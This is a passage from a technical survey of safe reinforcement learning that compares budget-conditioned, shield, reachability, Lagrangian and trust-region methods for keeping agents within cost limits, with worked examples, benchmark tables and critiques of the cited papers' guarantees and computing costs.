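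Brahmanage and Kumar extend their own method to several kinds of cost by allowing only actions that fit every budget. This can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose one action uses 2 units of fuel and causes no wear, another uses no fuel and causes 2 units of wear, and the agent has a budget of 1 for each. Either budget can be met separately, because the minimum fuel use and the minimum wear are both zero, but neither action fits both budgets. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin toss would meet both limits on average.

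### Learning from recorded data

Brahmanage and Kumar apply the method to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent can't break the limit during training because it doesn't act during training. The risk comes when someone first runs the finished policy. Their algorithm, BCRL, has three stages:

1. **Learn the least costs.** The algorithm can't reliably judge actions that are missing from the data, so it doesn't search over all actions for the cheapest. It uses a lopsided average of the recorded ones that gives low costs more weight. If the records at C contained quick and slow equally often, one of the settings used would estimate D\*(C) as 2. The true minimum is 1 and the plain average is 3.5.
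2. **Add budgets to the data.** The algorithm gives each recorded step a random budget large enough for the recorded action, then calculates the next budget. This keeps every step, including those from episodes that went over the limit.
3. **Learn to earn reward.** The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions at each state and budget, with more weight on those that earned more than expected.

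As with Sauté, a designer can change the trained policy's limit without retraining. At each budget, the policy was trained only on actions that fit, but a neural network may still produce one that doesn't, and no filter would block it.

The tested agents didn't use the soft update when they ran, either. At step t of an episode with H steps, an agent that has incurred a cost of c so far sets its budget to

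b = [ (d0 − c) / (H − t) ] × ( 1 + γ + γ² + … ), with H − t terms in the sum

The first factor divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. The second converts that per-step amount into a discounted total. With a limit of 20, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the agent starts with b = 2. Brahmanage and Kumar take this pacing rule from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The method in that paper, CAPS, trains several policies with different degrees of caution and switches between them as the budget changes.

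The theorem doesn't cover budgets set this way, and the pacing may account for much of the agents' safety. In most tasks, nearly all the recorded actions fit the budget once it reaches 15, so checking whether an action fits restricts the agent mainly when pacing keeps b small.

### Results on the offline benchmark

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 simulated tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline learning. They compared it with CAPS and three other methods that can adapt to new limits. CDT predicts the next action from a target reward and a target cost, while CCAC and LSPC first train a generative model on the recorded behaviour.

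The table gives average reward, then average cost. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 matches the best. Cost is divided by the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. Each task's result is an average over three limits, three training runs and 20 episodes.

| Method | Safety Gym, 21 robot tasks | Bullet, 8 robot tasks | MetaDrive, 9 driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
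| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41, 3.18 | 0.54, 1.07 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

BCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, while CAPS did so on 34. BCRL's rewards were slightly higher than those of CAPS on the robot tasks and far higher on the driving tasks.

Other recent methods earn more reward but meet the limit less consistently. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost penalty to a model like CDT. The method averaged a reward of 0.59 on 17 of the Safety Gym tasks, compared with 0.47 for BCRL on the same tasks, but it exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks tested across the benchmark. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su and colleagues, 2025) reports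 meeting the limit on 35 of 38 tasks.

These scores can hide violations. The benchmark limits average episode cost, not the cost at each state, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes. Averaging over three different limits can also let low costs under one limit offset violations under another. On the PointButton1 task, BCRL's mean cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Some results must have exceeded the limit, because the standard deviation could have been at most 0.41 if they had all stayed within it.

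The comparison with LSPC depends on how the final policy is chosen. The table shows policies from the end of training. When Brahmanage and Kumar instead picked each method's best policy from a longer run, LSPC did better than BCRL on the driving tasks, with a higher average reward (0.72 versus 0.69) and about half the cost (0.40 versus 0.81). But picking the best policy requires a simulator, which an offline learner may not have.

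BCRL also needed careful tuning. On the BallRun task, a small change in how the algorithm estimates reward values raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.30 times the limit. On CarCircle2, stopping the training of the cost estimates halfway raised the cost from 0.53 to 3.36 times the limit, although Brahmanage and Kumar call the effect of poorly trained cost estimates minor.

The benchmark provides little evidence that the soft update itself improves safety. A version of BCRL that subtracted actual costs during training also met the average limit on all 38 tasks, possibly because both versions used the same pacing rule when they ran. The driving results in the table come from the subtracting version. The soft version earned only 0.48 on the driving tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar describe the transitions in these tasks as deterministic, so the two updates should be identical. Errors in the estimated least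 costs could explain why the results differ.

### Steering ships through the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained agents on about two years of tracking data from tankers and cargo ships in the Singapore Strait. The agent steers one ship in a simulator while the others repeat their recorded paths. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and a cost of 1 for each step that brings it within 555 metres of another ship. The tests used the most crowded fifth of the recorded situations.

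| | Steps too close to another ship | Goal reached | Average distance from the captain's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |

BCRL reached the goal most often and came too close to other ships slightly less often than the captains did. It also had the highest rate of close encounters among the learned policies, although the two lowest rates came from agents that rarely or never reached the goal. CCAC's ship travelled at 21 metres per second, nearly five times the captains' average speed. The published results show that the policy is useful, but they compare rates of close encounters rather than total costs against a budget, so they don't test whether the conversion kept to a limit. The other ships also couldn't react to the agent, whereas real ships would.

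### Dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps

An agent can also use pacing without computing any least costs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses it in a shield, a program that checks a trained policy's actions before the agent carries them out. Before each step, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield calculates

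threshold = remaining budget / remaining steps

and tightens the result when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the immediate cost of the proposed action is within the threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it takes a safer fallback action. Chow and colleagues' step-wise surrogate also gave each step an equal share, but that share was fixed. Here, the agent can use later what it saves early on.

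Tomashevskiy proves three results:

- **Each step.** Every action the agent takes has a cost within the threshold at that step.
- **The whole episode.** If the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, the total cost is within the budget.
- **Reward.** The shield changes the expected total reward by at most ηΔ / (1 − γ). Here η is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes at any step, Δ is the largest change in one step's reward when it does, and γ is the discount factor on rewards.

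The condition in the second result often fails, because the shield divides any unused budget again at each step. With a budget of 6 and four steps, an agent that incurs no cost has thresholds of 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12.5, more than the budget. But the condition is unnecessary, because an action within the threshold uses at most one share of the remaining budget, so the remaining budget cannot fall below zero.

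The third result assumes that the shield affects rewards only at the steps where it intervenes. In most tasks, a different action also leads to a different state, which can change all later rewards.

The budget guarantee therefore depends on the first result, whose proof assumes that a fallback action within the threshold always exists. This assumption is false on route B. The agent has 6 left in its budget and three steps to go, so the threshold is 2, but its only action, B, has a cost of 4. The agent can still stay within the budget, because going slow after B brings the total to 5.

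At C, the outcome depends on when the shield counts the cost of going quick. If it counts the cost at the next state, every action at C appears to have zero cost, so the agent may go quick after B and finish with a total of 10. If it counts the cost at C, the threshold after A is 6/2 = 3, so the shield blocks quick even though the episode would meet the budget exactly. The least costs in budget-conditioned reachability avoid the first problem because they include every cost that follows an action.

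### The driving experiments

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The same trained policy drove with and without the shield.

| Task | Collision rate, no shield | Collision rate, with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
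| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

The average collision rate fell by 91.6% compared with an unshielded agent. That was the only comparison, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the budget from that of blocking dangerous actions in general. A shield with a fixed threshold might have done as well. Tomashevskiy reports no total costs, rewards or intervention rates, so readers can't check the results about the budget and the reward.

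The detailed tables also appear to contain errors. For the unshielded agent in the merging task, the collision rates at the three higher levels of change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances to other vehicles, 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, have the same leading digits. Many of the standard deviations are also identical for collision rate, proximity risk and distance, which are different quantities. Until someone reproduces the experiments, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

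## Does a converted limit make every step safe?

A converted limit still applies to a total cost, so a single step can use up the whole budget, or more if the limit applies only to an average. This is easy to miss because researchers use "hard" for several different guarantees. Satija and colleagues present backward value functions as a way to meet hard constraints, but their method limits an expected total. Zuo and Stradi use "hard" for a limit on the expected cost of each policy the agent runs. Zhao and colleagues reserve it for a limit that every step must meet. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use it for a limit of zero, so any cost is a failure.

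### Which guarantee implies which

The table compares these guarantees for tasks where costs are never negative. Most of the counterexamples come from the two-route example.

| Guarantee | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No episode has any cost | All the guarantees below | |
| Every episode costs at most 6 | The mean cost is at most 6, and so is the cost of each step | Every step costs at most 5. Going quick after route A has a step of cost 6. |
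| Every step costs at most 6 | A four-step episode costs at most 24 | The mean cost is at most 6. Always going quick costs 8 on average. |
| The mean cost is at most 6 | At most 60% of episodes cost 10 or more | Any limit on single steps. One step could cost 600 in 1% of episodes. |

A strict enough limit on each step keeps the total within the budget. Chow and colleagues' step-wise surrogate uses such a limit, but no policy in the two-route example can meet it.

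Wachi and colleagues compare seven types of constraint and prove that a cumulative limit is a special case of a limit on each step if the threshold can change over time. Their proof uses the remaining budget as the threshold for each step, as in Sauté RL.

The result is of limited use because nobody can write down these thresholds in advance. A two-route agent that remembers its route can incur a cost of 4 at the second step or 6 at the fourth, but not both. Any fixed list of thresholds that allows each of these costs also allows both in one episode, for a total of 10. Under an expected limit, the threshold is the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy that the agent is still choosing. With two junctions in a row, thresholds fixed in advance would let the agent use the same allowance at both, which is also why the backward-value linear program fails.

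### A budget of zero

All these guarantees become the same condition when the budget is zero. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the agent has probability zero of visiting a state with a positive cost. Discounting doesn't change this, because a discounted positive cost is still positive. Wagner and colleagues can therefore train an agent on an expected cost and, in principle, get a policy that is safe at every step.

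A zero budget also makes simultaneous changes safe in the backward-value and Lyapunov methods, if the cost values are exact. An action passes the check only if the agent would incur no further cost by taking it and then returning to its old policy. Such an action leads only to states where the old policy incurs no cost, and the same is true of every permitted action after it. The agent can therefore change its choices in every state at once and still incur no cost.

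But many of the guarantees for learning depend on the policy's cost being below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero because costs are never negative. As a result, the small-step rule of Satija and colleagues allows no change to the policy, the logarithm in the barrier method is undefined, and methods that need a strictly feasible starting policy can't be used.

A limit of zero also causes problems for standard training methods. A Lagrangian method raises the weight on cost when the agent is over the limit and lowers it when the agent is under. The agent can never be under a limit of zero, so the weight never falls. If the weight starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe, and if it starts too high, the agent stays overcautious.

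Constrained policy optimization has a different problem: its recovery updates can trap an agent. The algorithm searches for a zero-cost policy close to the current one. If there is none, it ignores reward and makes a recovery update that reduces cost as much as possible. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the best policy goes to a second state and takes a safe action there, but that state also has an unsafe action. An agent that sometimes takes the unsafe action can reduce its cost by visiting the second state less often. The limit on the size of each update also prevents the probability of an action from reaching zero, so the agent never finishes recovering. If it initially visits the second state 30% of the time, it can never earn more than 30% of the best reward.

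Their own method, SB-TRPO, has no separate recovery phase. At each update, the algorithm calculates the largest cost reduction it can achieve, requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and otherwise tries to raise reward. In practice, it mixes the step that best improves reward with the step that best reduces cost. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise the cost by 1. A mixture of five sixths of the cost step and one sixth of the reward step lowers the cost by 1.5, which is 75% of 2.

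With exact calculations and finitely many states, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable level, and the reward converges to the best available at that cost. The practical version guarantees only that a small enough step reduces the cost.

Wagner and colleagues trained agents for 20 million steps on each of seven simulated robot tasks and gave every competing method a cost limit of zero. The table shows five of the tasks. Each entry gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, with the reward for any episode that had a violation set to zero.

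| Method | Car circling | Car pushing a box | Simple robot reaching goals | Car reaching goals | Swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 71%, 0.38 | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 | 98%, 48 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 99%, 0.96 | 93%, −1.3 | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 | 99%, −3.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 86%, 7.5 | 65%, −0.13 | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 | 57%, 18 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 81%, 11 | 89%, −0.19 | 79%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.23 | 33%, 1.3 |

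SB-TRPO was the only one of these methods to earn a positive reward on all five tasks while keeping most episodes free of violations. But about a third of its goal-reaching episodes still broke a limit meant to allow no violations. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and they recommend extra safeguards at deployment. They also assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

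Raising the competing methods' cost limit to 15 made their agents much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing their reward.

### From a total to the chance of any violation

A designer who can accept a small chance of violation can get it from an expected budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to choose the cost. In effect, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is δ, the acceptable chance of a violation. Let U be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. An episode with any violation has U of at least 1, so

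P(any violation) ≤ E[U] ≤ δ

Discounting weakens this bound. An unsafe step at time t then adds only γ^t to the cost, so late violations are cheap. The bound becomes

P(any violation) ≤ δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the episode

Suppose δ is 1% and an episode has 500 steps. With γ = 0.999, κ is about 1.3 and the chance of a violation is at most 1.3%. With γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so the bound is 30%. For an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300, so the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the budget by κ, but at γ = 0.99 this would leave the 500-step agent with only a thirtieth of its budget.

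The conversion can also rule out acceptable policies. If an agent enters an unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time, it meets a 1% limit on the chance of violation. But it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, fifty times the budget of 0.01. The two limits are equivalent if the first violation ends the episode and there is no discounting.

Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a margin set by the errors in the agent's estimates. Keeping that margin small takes a lot of data. For a 500-step task, their formula requires at least 30 billion episodes per update to estimate the average number of unsafe steps to within 0.01, with a 1% chance of error. Estimating the chance of a violation instead would take at least 120,000 episodes, because each episode then counts as 0 or 1 rather than up to 500. But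 they found that limiting this chance directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

Their experiments used fewer episodes than the theory requires. Even so, after training in simulation, a real humanoid robot crawled and squatted within its height limits, and a small drone avoided obstacles moving toward it.

### Looking ahead for the worst step

An agent can meet a per-step limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. When it is 8 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything, but it no longer has a safe action.

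Reachability methods, which come from control theory, deal with this by predicting the worst future step instead of the total cost. Let h(x) be positive if state x breaks the limit, and zero or negative otherwise. V_h(x) is the largest value of h that the agent will encounter from x onward if it does its best to keep that value low. If nothing is random, it satisfies

Q_h(x, a) = max( h(x), V_h(x′) )

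where V_h(x) is the lowest Q_h of any action at x. The feasible set contains every state with V_h(x) ≤ 0. From these states the agent can stay safe forever by taking only actions with Q_h ≤ 0. Budget-conditioned reachability looks ahead in a similar way, but it adds up costs instead of taking the maximum.

To make learning converge, these methods usually add a discount factor:

Q_h(x, a) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max( h(x), V_h(x′) )

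The discount can hide a small violation. Suppose h is −3 now and will be 0.02 from the next step onward. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.03 + 0.0198 = −0.0102, so the state appears feasible. With γ = 0.999, the value is about 0.017, so the state correctly appears infeasible.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses these values to train a policy with two modes. In the feasible set, the agent seeks reward among the actions that appear safe. Outside it, the agent tries to reduce the worst future violation. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. It can learn that passing an obstacle on the left or right is safe, while a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution may put probability on the unsafe path between them.

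The next table gives results for two tasks with speed limits, averaged over five training runs. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step episode.

| Method | Type of limit | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | Every step | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| RAC | Every step | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
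| RESPO | Every step | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | Expected budget of 25 | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | Expected budget of 25 | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |

A per-step formulation doesn't ensure safety by itself. Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks, but two of the five RAC agents broke the speed limit at almost every step of the cheetah task. RAC here is a reachability method, not the quantile-based method of the same name by Yang and colleagues.

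Safe Score Matching doesn't guarantee safety during training either. Its cost on the speed-limit tasks peaked in the first 100,000 of a million training steps. On a simulated quadrotor, the trained policy broke a limit in 2.2% of 500 episodes. Using 32 candidate actions instead of 8 to estimate V_h during training eliminated these violations, but the average distance from the target state at the end of an episode rose from 0.32 to 0.45.

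The remaining risk comes mainly from errors in the learned Q_h. If these errors never exceed a known amount, the agent can exclude unsafe actions by requiring Q_h to be at least that far below zero. Li and colleagues prove this, but they used no such margin in their experiments and acknowledge that the error is hard to bound.

### A separate price for each state

A Lagrangian method can also enforce a limit at each state, but a single weight on cost is poorly suited to this. It penalizes risk equally everywhere, which can make the agent too cautious in safe areas and too bold near hazards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to give each state its own weight, λ(x).

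Let F(x) be the discounted number of future unsafe steps from x, and let d be the largest value allowed. The target for the new weight is

max( λ(x) + ρ [ F(x) − d ], 0 )

where ρ sets the speed of adjustment. With ρ = 5, d = 0.1 and a current weight of 2, a state with F = 0.5 gets a new weight of 4, while a state with F = 0 gets 1.5.

If d were zero, no weight could fall, the same problem that Lagrangian methods have with a zero budget. Zhang and colleagues set d to 0.1 in their experiments to avoid overcautious policies, but this weakens the limit. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state meets the limit even if a single unsafe step is certain to occur 230 steps later, or if there is a 10% chance of one at the next step.

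Earlier networks of this kind were unstable because the weights lagged behind the policy and then overshot, and the network spread each overshoot to neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that responds to violations immediately, and train the network to match the target weights instead of adjusting its parameters directly. On eight simulated tasks, their agent had the best overall balance of reward and cost, with smaller swings during training. It also learned to raise the weights around obstacles as its speed increased, because it needed more distance to brake.

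They prove that the weights converge and that any policy the method settles on is optimal. The proof assumes that F is convex in the policy, meaning that averaging two policies never gives a higher F than the average of their values. This assumption can easily be false. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent goes quick at both of two junctions. A policy that goes quick at just one of them is always safe, but averaging the two such policies gives one that goes quick half the time at each junction and causes harm in a quarter of episodes.

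### Why safe training needs prior knowledge

Zhao and colleagues observe that every theoretical guarantee in their survey depends on assumptions about the environment or prior knowledge of it. No algorithm can avoid this dependence. Suppose an agent knows only that one of two actions in its first state is safe. It must choose one of them with probability at least 1/2, and that action may be the unsafe one. No learning algorithm can reduce this risk, because the agent has no data yet. If only one of ten actions is safe, the chance of an immediate violation can be at least 90%.

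A safe starting policy protects the first step, but an agent that knows nothing about other actions can't improve on that policy. Any untried action might be unsafe, so the agent would have to follow the starting policy forever.

A budget on expected cost leaves more room to try untested actions than a limit that every step must meet. A two-route agent that always takes the slow route has 3 of its budget left. If it knows that no state costs more than 6, it can try the quick route half the time without ever having seen the result, because this adds at most 3 to the expected cost. A limit on every step rules out even a tiny probability of trying an unsafe action.

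The agent therefore needs knowledge that lets it judge actions before trying them. Zhao and colleagues describe several forms:

| Knowledge | How the agent uses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | It calculates which states a plan could reach and rejects unsafe plans | Equations are rarely available for complex robots |
| An accurate simulator | It tests each proposed action in the simulator first | The simulator must match reality |
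| A safe policy and a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change | It explores gradually outward from a region known to be safe | The limit is hard to verify |
| Recorded data covering the possible states | It learns a model with margins of error and allows for them when choosing actions | The data needed grow rapidly with the number of state variables |

Even with such knowledge, checking only the next state isn't enough. One method in the survey, SafeExpOpt-MDP, lets the agent enter a state only if that state is safe under the worst-case prediction error and the agent can return to a safe state from there. This keeps the agent out of states like that of the car 8 metres from the wall.

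Wachi and colleagues list ten online methods for almost-sure limits on each step, and nine of them guarantee safety during training. They also list two for almost-sure limits on cumulative cost, and neither has that guarantee. The difference is probably due more to stronger assumptions in the per-step methods than to an easier problem. For example, Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, one of the nine, assumes that actions have linear effects, which Zhao and colleagues say is false for most real systems.

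## What do these methods cost to compute?

Training a safe agent takes computing time for each policy update, as well as experience to learn from. On a real robot, collecting that experience can take far longer than the computing. Some methods also add computation before every action, even after training. Two standard approaches serve as baselines for the conversions: Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and constrained policy optimization, which calculates the best small change to the policy.

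### Adjusting a price on cost

In a Lagrangian method, each unit of cost has a price λ, zero or more. Satija and colleagues give the objective as

V(x0) − λ [ D(x0) − d0 ]

The policy changes to raise this quantity, while λ changes to lower it. After each update, the algorithm sets

new λ = max( 0, λ + η [ D(x0) − d0 ] )

where η controls the speed of adjustment. For any fixed price, the task is an ordinary one with reward r − λd, so a standard algorithm can solve it. The added computation is small: a second critic to estimate cost, and one number to adjust.

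The difficulty is that the multiplier λ adjusts late. In the two-route example, quick is worth 10 − 6λ at junction C and slow is worth −λ, so the agent prefers quick while λ is below 2. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.15, and the agent switches to the best policy after each update to λ. Always going quick costs 8, which is 2 over the budget, so each update adds 0.3. After seven updates λ is 2.1 and the agent switches to always going slow. Slow costs 3, so λ drops to 1.65 and the agent goes back to quick. It then repeats a cycle of three quick policies and two slow ones. The average cost over the cycle is 6, which meets the budget, but three of the five policies cost 8.

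With η ten times smaller, the Lagrange multiplier swings less, but the agent runs 67 policies over the limit before it first switches. A policy that changes gradually would swing less abruptly, though the multiplier would still lag behind it. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the resulting unsafe behaviour when the multiplier is too low and excessive caution when it is too high.

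Satija and colleagues note that learning a Lagrange multiplier makes actor-critic training harder to tune. Training already runs at two speeds, because the critic has to keep up with the policy, and the multiplier adds a third, slower one. Belouadah and colleagues found that Lagrangian PPO was also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. Trying several starting values requires a full training run for each, which can take much more computation than the extra critic.

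### Calculating the price at each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters. CPO looks for the Δ that maximises

g · Δ

subject to

c + a · Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ · HΔ ≤ δ

Here g and a are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, and c is the current cost minus the budget. The Fisher information matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one, inside what is called a trust region. (SB-TRPO, the method for zero budgets, also works within one.)

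The solution has the form

Δ = s H⁻¹ ( g − νa )

where s sets the length of the step and ν is a price on cost. CPO calculates ν afresh from the current gradients, so the price doesn't lag as it does in a Lagrangian method. If no step can satisfy both conditions, CPO makes its recovery update, which is the longest permitted step in the direction −H⁻¹a.

Suppose the two-route agent takes the quick route with probability 0.2 and δ is 0.01. Its cost is 4, so the budget would let the probability rise by 0.4, but the trust region allows a rise of only 0.057. After six updates the probability is 0.594. The budget limits the seventh update, which brings the probability to 0.6. An agent that starts at 0.9 has a cost of 7.5, and its probability would have to fall by 0.3 to be feasible. The trust region allows a fall of only 0.042, so the agent is still over the limit after one recovery update.

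The budget calculation is exact here because cost is a linear function of the probability. With a neural network, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the distance between policies as quadratic. It also averages over states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit different ones.

Handling the matrix H takes the most computation. The policy network that Satija and colleagues used for the cheetah has about 7,300 parameters, so H would have 53 million entries. CPO avoids building H by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and a program can do this without storing H. A line search then tries the full step, followed by shorter ones, until the new policy passes a check on the sampled data.

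Satija and colleagues estimate the extra work per update at order n_cg + n_ls, where n_cg is the number of conjugate-gradient steps and n_ls the number of line-search steps. Belouadah and colleagues set both to 15 in their experiments. CPO needs both H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a, and each takes 15 multiplications by H, for a total of 30. Each multiplication usually takes at least as much work as computing a gradient over the same data. Lagrangian PPO made up to ten passes over each round of data, so by this rough count CPO's policy update takes at least three times as much computation. The difference in total training time would be smaller, because both methods also have to simulate the task and train their critics.

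Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that trust-region methods take a great deal of computation and that Lagrangian methods are more efficient. The extra computation didn't improve compliance in the experiments by Belouadah and colleagues. The next table gives costs late in training on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

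| Task | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Point robot, goals | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| Car, goals | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| Car, buttons | 33.3 | 25.8 |

Lagrangian PPO had the lower cost on all four tasks, and neither method consistently earned more reward.

### What the conversions add

The backward-value agent needs one more critic than a Lagrangian agent, to estimate past cost. The safety layer needs one gradient of the cost critic with respect to the action, followed by a few multiplications, so it requires no matrix inversion or line search.

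Satija and colleagues also claim an advantage over the Lyapunov method, which in its general form solves a linear program to divide the unused budget among the states. This advantage is limited, because the learning algorithms of Chow and colleagues use the equal allowance, which doesn't require that program. With a finite set of actions, both methods then solve the same kind of small linear program at each state. For four actions and one cost limit, a computer could solve it by comparing the four single actions and the six possible pairs.

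The two methods also need a similar number of estimates. The backward-value agent learns past cost, while the Lyapunov agent in the grid world learns how many steps remain. This fits with Satija and colleagues' report that their method's running times are "almost identical" to those of the Lyapunov baseline. They give no figures for this comparison, and for CPO they count extra steps instead of measuring time.

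The version that needs little compute is also the one without the feasibility guarantee. Satija and colleagues suggest enforcing the small updates their theorem requires with a formulation similar to CPO, which would bring back the Fisher matrix. Updates that small would also mean tens of thousands of them in the grid world, however quick each one is.

Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state, which requires very little extra computation in a neural network. One more input to a layer of 200 units adds 200 weights to a network that may have 14,000. The agent also needs no cost critic, because the penalty for exceeding the budget is part of the reward. A table of states grows much faster. In a grid of 625 cells with a cost of 1 per obstacle and a budget of 5, the remaining budget can take six values, from 0 to 5, while the agent stays within the limit, so the agent has 3,750 combinations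 to learn instead of 625.

Budget-conditioned reachability adds roughly a second reinforcement-learning problem, to learn the least costs, but the designer has to solve it only once per environment. A Lagrangian method generally has to be trained again for each new budget.

### A grid with 625 states

Chow and colleagues give formulas for the amount of computation needed for small problems with a known model. Let |X| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions and K the number of iterations until the method converges.

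- **Dual linear program:** order |X|³ |A|³
- **Lyapunov iteration:** order K |X| |A|³ + K |X|² |A|²

The dual linear program has one unknown for each pair of state and action, and the work of solving it grows with the cube of that number. In the Lyapunov formula, the first term is the work of solving the small linear programs at each state, and the second is the work of updating the Q-function.

The grid world has 625 states and 4 actions, or 2,500 state-action pairs. Solving the dual program takes about 2,500³, or 15.6 billion, operations. Each Lyapunov iteration takes 40,000 operations for the linear programs and 6.25 million for the Q-function. If the number of iterations, K, is 20, the total is 126 million operations, about 1/124 of the number for the dual program.

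The value of 20 for K is an assumption, and the comparison depends heavily on it. By these formulas, Lyapunov iteration takes less computation than the dual program only if K is below about 2,500, the number of state-action pairs. Chow and colleagues say that K is much smaller than this in practice. Their worst-case K for safe value iteration is of the order of T, or 200 here. For safe policy iteration it is of the order of |X| |A| T log T, or 2.6 million, and the Lyapunov method would then take about a thousand times as much computation as the dual program.

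The published total for safe policy iteration also leaves out the T|X|² operations needed to evaluate each new policy. This term is larger than |X|²|A|² whenever T exceeds |A|². In the grid world, where T is 200 and |A|² is 16, evaluation alone takes 78 million operations per iteration.

| Method | One iteration | K = 20 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov iteration, published formula | 6.3 million | 126 million | 1.3 billion |
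| Safe policy iteration, including evaluation | 78 million | 1.6 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Dual linear program | does not apply | 15.6 billion | 15.6 billion |

With evaluation included, the advantage at K = 20 shrinks from a factor of 124 to a factor of 10, and at K = 200 it disappears. A K of 200 is plausible. In the four-step two-route example, each update closed a quarter of the remaining gap to the best policy. With 50-step episodes and still only one decision, each update would close a fiftieth of the remaining gap, and the agent would need about 230 updates to close 99% of the original gap.

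These figures are more useful for showing how the work grows than for predicting running times. Doubling the length and width of the grid quadruples the number of states, which multiplies the dual program's work by 64 and the main Lyapunov terms by 16. The formulas omit constant factors and assume that any state can lead to any other in one move, but in a grid each move leads only to neighbouring cells. Code that skips the impossible moves could evaluate a policy in about 500,000 operations instead of 78 million, and a good linear-programming solver can skip them too.

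### CSPO: a correction for the late price

Recent work has mostly tried to repair Lagrangian methods instead of making trust-region methods cheaper. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the learned price but adds to it as soon as the policy exceeds the limit:

effective price = λ + α × excess / slope²

The excess is how far the expected cost is over the budget, and the slope is the length of the cost gradient. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1.

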